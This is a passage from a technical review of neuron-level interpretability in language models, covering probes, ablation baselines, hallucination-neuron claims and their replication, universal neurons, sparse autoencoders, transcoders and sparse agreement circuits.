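Antverg and Belinkov studied the difference between the information a model encodes and the information it uses. They ranked the values in multilingual BERT in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, by the Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, and by the difference of means. A probe can classify well even if it ranks the values poorly. When the linear probe could use only a few values, it did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own.

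They then changed the top-ranked values and measured how this affected the model's word predictions with respect to the property. Ranking by difference of means was not the best method for probing, but the model used the values it ranked highest more than those ranked highest by either probe. The values that encoded the property only partly overlapped with the values the model used. A probe's success with a set of neurons is therefore not enough reason to choose them for an intervention.

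A model's reports of a neuron's activation can be accurate even when they don't depend on the neuron. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained Llama-3.2-1B to report the activation of one of its own neurons. The reports correlated well with the real values on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value during the run, the reports often didn't match the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The model had learned to estimate the activation from other signals that normally vary with it. Training on replaced values largely fixed this. A probe can't detect such a shortcut, because the neuron and the other signals vary together on unaltered text.

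Huang and colleagues also tested whether the GPT-4 descriptions identify neurons that control the model's behaviour. They ran GPT-2 XL on sentences such as "The capital of Canada is", but replaced some neurons' activations with those from the same sentence about another country. If those neurons encode which country the sentence is about, the model should name the other country's capital. Other tasks involved numbers and verb tenses.

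Neurons with a relevant description did no better than random neurons on most tasks, though they did somewhat better on numbers. Neurons selected because they fired on the relevant words did much better than either group. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the causal effect. So the relevant neurons existed, but the descriptions did not identify them reliably. That 20% is over a thousand neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

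### What should replace the activation?

Testing whether a model needs a neuron requires replacing the neuron's activation with another value, and the choice of value can decide the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on French text and 3 on all other text, and a tenth of the text is French. The table shows how much each replacement changes the activation.

| Replacement | On French | On other text |
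|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | −3 |
| Average over all text (3.1) | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Average over other text (3) | −1 | 0 |
| Usual value plus random noise of typical size 2 | About 2 up or down | About 2 up or down |

Setting the activation to zero removes the information about French, but it also removes a constant 3 that later layers may rely on. The model could then get worse on every language, which would make the neuron look generally important. To remove only the signal for French, one has to replace the activation with its average over other text.

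Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can also be the wrong choice. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in ten and zero on the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes. Zero is the more natural replacement because it is this neuron's normal "off" value. Copying the activation from a matched input, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids both problems but requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the property being tested.

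Adding noise to a neuron shows how sensitive the model is to a disturbance in that neuron, but enough noise will damage almost any model. The noise tests on skill neurons are informative mainly because the researchers also added noise to random neurons for comparison.

The "English" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B seemed unimportant when they were set to zero, but important when they were set to their usual values on other languages.

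### Backup neurons and controls

Removing one neuron may change nothing because another neuron has the same effect. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 2 on French text, and a later neuron fires when their sum is above 1. If we set one of them to zero, the sum falls from 4 to 2 and the later neuron still fires. It stops only if we set both to zero. Testing the neurons one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the later neuron needs at least one of them to be active.

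In the LSTM, other number units compensated on the simplest sentences when the long-range ones were removed. Later layers may also contribute more when a signal is missing. Quirke and colleagues prevented this for the German neuron by holding those layers at their normal activations, but this method measures only the neuron's direct effect. A small effect from removing one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Removing groups of similar neurons is a better test.

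A large effect from removing a set of neurons is hard to interpret without a control. The usual control is to remove random neurons, but a random neuron may hardly ever fire. Setting dead neurons like those in OPT to zero changes nothing, so almost any set of active neurons would look important by comparison. The random neurons should come from the same layers as the chosen ones and fire about as often. Ideally, their contributions to the residual stream should also be of similar size, since changing the activation of a neuron with large output weights disrupts the model more.

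To check whether an effect is specific, one has to test the model on other tasks, because a comparison with random neurons doesn't show this. The tasks must include some with the same answer format, since a model that stops giving usable answers will fail at everything. One also has to test the neurons on new data, because neurons that represent a property in general should have the same effect on a dataset other than the one used to choose them.

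### Do models have hallucination neurons?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that a tiny set of feed-forward neurons predicts when a model will hallucinate and also influences how readily it complies with users. They had each model answer trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured the size of its contribution relative to the whole layer's output $h$,

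$$\frac{\lVert a_j\,w_{\text{out}}^{j}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

and averaged it over the tokens that contained the answer. They trained a linear probe to pick out wrong answers, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and kept the neurons with positive weights.

In six models, the selected neurons were at most 0.035% of all neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on them identified wrong answers to new trivia questions with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, the accuracies were 71.0% and 56.0%. When the researchers multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3, higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to incorrect criticism and follow harmful instructions. This test varied only the selected neurons, so it doesn't show what amplifying others would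 do.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested these claims with five checks. They used Gemma 3 4B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B, with 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). They selected two to ten neurons each time.

The neurons still predicted wrong answers. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on BioASQ, but only 0.63 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say that their margins exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the comparison isn't valid. Their margin is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original margin is the accuracy with the chosen neurons minus the accuracy with random ones. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded questions that the model declined to answer. Some of their neurons might therefore detect "I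 don't know" rather than a false statement.

Three of the checks asked whether the selected neurons were the only ones that could do the job. Here are the results for Gemma:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Closely correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between repeated selections | Also selected with a different penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
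| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

"Closely correlated" means a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7. The overlap is the Jaccard similarity between selections from resampled data. When each selection has ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means that two selections share about six. This is far more than chance would produce, but which neurons are selected still depends a lot on the sample.

The last column follows from how the penalties treat neurons that carry the same information. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 2. The penalty that Gao and colleagues used adds up the absolute weights, so it equals 2 for both (2, 0) and (1, 1), and tiny differences in the data determine which neuron the probe keeps. A penalty on squared weights equals 4 for (2, 0) but 2 for (1, 1), so it spreads the weight over both neurons. When the two penalties select almost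 entirely different neurons, many neurons probably carry similar information and the short list is partly arbitrary.

Selecting neurons separately on each dataset gave a similar result. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The information still generalised across datasets, even though the selected neurons mostly differed. A probe trained on one dataset always did better than chance on the others, with an AUROC of 0.87 when trained on TriviaQA and tested on BioASQ.

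The remaining check tested whether changing the neurons changes the model's accuracy. Cavus and colleagues set the neurons to zero or doubled their activations, using 500 held-out questions and five random seeds. For comparison, they changed the same number of random neurons in the same layers, but did not match them for how often they fire. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Set to zero | Doubled | Random neurons changed |
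|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

They conclude that the neurons have a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce. The results support this only weakly. In Gemma, changing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4 points lost by zeroing the chosen neurons. In MedGemma, changing random neurons shifted accuracy twice as much as zeroing the chosen ones, but in the opposite direction. Their significance test compares the model with the chosen neurons zeroed to the unchanged model, not to the model with random neurons changed.

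Another problem for the idea that these neurons cause hallucinations is that removing them made the models less accurate. The models may have refused to answer more often, which would lower accuracy even if they made fewer false statements, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish refusals from false answers. Cavus and colleagues also kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that are more active on correct answers, so zeroing the set may have removed helpful neurons. Doubling the activations lowered accuracy in both models too, which would fit both changes disrupting the models in general.

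None of this refutes the original results on compliance, which Cavus and colleagues didn't try to reproduce. They also didn't check whether the interventions damaged the models' other abilities, and they call that check the most important next step. They propose a stricter control, which is to intervene on unselected neurons that correlate closely with the selected ones. If this has the same effect, a larger group of neurons carries the signal, and the probe's short list is only a sample of that group.

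## Is the single neuron the right unit to study?

The neurons that predicted hallucinations in Gemma seemed to be a sample from a larger group that carried the same information. A list of labelled neurons describes a model poorly if many neurons carry the same signal or one neuron carries several, even when researchers check each label carefully.

Most neurons don't have a good label. GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons had an average score of 0.15, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) assume in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that neurons usually have no simple interpretation. Superposition would explain this. If each feature is spread over several neurons, as "social security" is in Pythia, looking at one neuron at a time shows only fragments of features.

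### Neurons that recur across training runs

If it were arbitrary which neuron ends up with which property, then training the same model from a new random start should give unrelated neurons. The comparison of five GPT-2 copies by Gurnee and colleagues tests this. Their score for neuron $i$ in one copy is its excess correlation with the other four,

$$\mathrm{excess}_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(r_{im}-s_{im}\right).$$

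Here $r_{im}$ is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in copy $m$, and $s_{im}$ is the highest correlation after a random rotation of that copy's layers. If a neuron's highest correlations average 0.8 and the baseline is 0.2, its excess is 0.6.

Only 1.3% of neurons in GPT2-medium and in Pythia-160M scored above 0.5, compared with 4.2% in GPT2-small. Because the score is an average, a neuron can score above 0.5 without having a counterpart in every copy. Neurons above 0.5 usually did have one in every copy, though, because their best correlations differed by only about 0.1 between the most and least similar copies.

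The recurring neurons fire rarely but strongly. They have large weights and a strongly negative offset, so the input to GELU is usually negative and occasionally very high, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. For most other neurons, this input follows a bell curve, as the sum of many small, unrelated influences also tends to do.

Gurnee and colleagues take the low percentages as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a model does. But a neuron without a counterpart can still be meaningful. Suppose a neuron in one copy fires on French and on tax forms, and a neuron in another copy fires on French and on recipes. If the three kinds of text are rare and equally common, the correlation is only about 0.5, so the neurons would fail the test even though both detect French. The test shows that most neurons have no counterpart that responds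 to the same combination of inputs, but it doesn't show that their individual responses are arbitrary.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracks the recurring neurons through training. They appear early, over 80% of them still qualify as recurring at later checkpoints, and ablating them significantly raises the loss. Their large weights could explain part of that increase.

### What changes as models grow

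Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of recurring neurons. The evidence is weak, because Pythia-160M is close to GPT2-small in size but has the same share as GPT2-medium.

Among the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models have single neurons for some rarer properties of text, but that the smallest models needed the fewest neurons for some of the simplest properties. Splitting could explain the second finding. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and online posts typed in capitals.

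Splitting can make a model look less specialised than it is. Suppose half of all capitalised tokens are abbreviations, and each neuron is perfectly accurate for its own category. The small model's neuron has an F1 of 1 for "all capitals". The large model's best neuron has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A researcher who used the same label for both models would conclude that the larger one represents capitals less cleanly.

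### Properties built from parts

In this example, a probe on all three of the large model's neurons would succeed where a probe on one fails. Superposition gives the same result, and so does a property that combines several others. The difference lies in which neurons fire together and in what else they fire on:

| How the model represents the property | Neurons that fire on one example | What else they fire on |
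|---|---|---|
| Separate kinds, such as athletes in different sports | Usually one | Little outside the property |
| A combination, such as "living female soccer player" | All of them | Other living people, other women, other players |
| Superposition, such as "social security" | All of them | Unrelated phrases |

Gurnee and colleagues point out that checking which neurons fire together identifies the first case but can't separate the other two. Separating them requires looking at each neuron's other triggers. If those triggers are coherent, as with a neuron for living people, the single neuron is a good unit to study and the label was too complex. Models can also combine parts across layers, which a probe on one layer can't detect.

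### Sparse autoencoders

The main alternative to studying neurons is to learn a new set of units. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $x$ of activations from the model and computes

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{enc}}^{i}\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_{\text{dec}}^{i}.$$

Each $f_i$ is the activation of one feature, and $\hat x$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ from the active features. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training minimises the average of

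$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert w_{\text{dec}}^{i}\rVert.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with only a few of them. A feature has input weights, an activation and output weights, like a neuron. But the autoencoder usually has far more features than $x$ has values, so it can give separate features to things that the model packs together.

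Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

People tend to find such features easier to understand than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the features significantly more interpretable. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), features from feed-forward layers scored about 0.6 for interpretability, roughly four times the score for neurons. Even the most active neurons scored below 0.4, while the most active features scored about 0.7.

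However, an autoencoder only approximates the model. The autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The features an autoencoder learns also vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that features found in more runs are easier to interpret on average, although many found in only one run are interpretable too. So the objection that neurons don't reliably recur across training runs also applies to learned features.

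In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features. They adapted LAPE to find features specific to each of 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. A feature had to be active on over 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its texts, and its rate in every other language had to be less than half as high. Of about two million features, 540 qualified. Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly on that language, while suppressing language neurons had weaker and less selective effects.

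They also guessed the language of a text by counting how often each language's features were active. This worked almost as well as fastText's dedicated classifier, whereas counting active neurons worked poorly. But counting favours the features, because at most 32 features per layer can be active on a token, while neurons often have small positive activations on irrelevant text. In Gemma 2, features and neurons both came close to fastText overall. The features also weren't always specific to one language, and one "Japanese" feature was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words too.

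### A hundred neurons for agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from January 2026, challenges the belief that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful units. It uses the subject-verb agreement task from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which a model reads, for example, "The secretaries near the cars" and should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers searched Llama 3.1 8B for a circuit, a small set of parts that produces this behaviour.

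They scored each neuron at each token position by

$$\Delta a_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb form and $\Delta a_j$ is the change in the neuron's activation when the relevant noun switches between singular and plural. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit $C$ and tested it on new sentences in two ways. First, they set all neurons outside the circuit to their average activations. Then they did the reverse and set only the circuit's neurons to their averages. The first test gives the circuit's faithfulness,

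$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the preference of the whole model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every neuron at its average. The second test gives its completeness, with the same formula but the preference that remains without the circuit in place of $m(C)$. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with every neuron at its average, 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.4 without the circuit, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. The ideal values are 1 and 0.

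About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores, which is as few as with autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output as "neurons", although that output has no privileged basis. Using the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of the derivative, which treats the non-linear steps as fixed for each input, closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

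A small circuit can still be hard to understand. A sentence about secretaries and cars doesn't contain a polysemantic neuron's other triggers, so the neuron can have one clear role in the circuit and still have no simple label overall. Agreement in short, formulaic sentences may also be an unusually easy case. The count treats one neuron at two positions as two and leaves out attention heads. The researchers acknowledge that a thorough circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

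They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer. A single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. These 23 neurons are clearly useful units, but the researchers chose them by hand, so the results don't show what the other 234 are like.

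Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found an even smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, in which 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the signal. The model learned agreement in the first 2% of training, but the circuit kept changing. At several checkpoints, they looked for the smallest set of neurons at the subject that accounted for at least half of the effect. That set had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, all from the earlier set. By step 50,000 it had grown to 41 and still included 20 of those 21, and 18 remained at the end of training. Within one training run, then, a core of individual neurons kept the same role, even though the attention head that used their output changed.

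### Learned features that copy neurons

Neurons and learned features may be more alike than the debate suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In the later layers of four Gemma models, these near-copies made up 6% to 37% of features but 58% to 83% of feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

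The copies were also the most reproducible features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 32,000 features from different starting points, 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million features, 22,000 appeared in both, and just under half of those were copies. This is good evidence that neurons are more than arbitrary coordinates. However, a feed-forward layer's output is by definition a sum of its neurons' contributions, so a transcoder can imitate the layer efficiently by copying neurons, whether or not the neurons mean anything.

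Transcoders do help detect phrases. For each of 1,500 two-token phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature and the neuron that best detected it. The example that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. This fits the evidence that phrases share neurons.

A compromise is to use groups of neurons as the units. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) learns such groups from a layer's activations, and a neuron can belong to several. The groups were as interpretable as autoencoder features and worked better for steering the model's output.

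### Different meanings at different strengths

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when they looked only at the strongest activations, but less so across the whole range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose that different ranges of a neuron's activation carry different concepts. Their "neurons" are values in the hidden state, not feed-forward neurons. For each concept, such as sports news, they take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a value over texts about that concept and assign it the range

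$$[\mu-2.5\,\sigma,\;\mu+2.5\,\sigma].$$

To remove a concept, they set a value to zero only when it falls within this range. They compared this with always setting the value to zero, using 30% of the values in the next-to-last layer of Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows how much accuracy fell, in percentage points.

| Task | Target concept, always zero | Target concept, range only | Other concepts, always zero | Other concepts, range only |
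|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges harmed the other concepts less, but still severely. Ranges this wide overlap a lot. If two concepts have means three standard deviations apart, about 31% of the second concept's values fall within the first one's range.

The design of the comparison also favours ranges. A concept's range covers about 99% of its own values, so zeroing only the values in that range should impair the model on that concept almost as much as zeroing every value. Values outside the range stay intact, which limits the effect on other concepts. The results therefore show that the values differ somewhat between concepts, but not that the model uses the ranges as separate signals. A more direct test would be to move a value from one concept's range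 into another's and check whether the model's answer changes to match.
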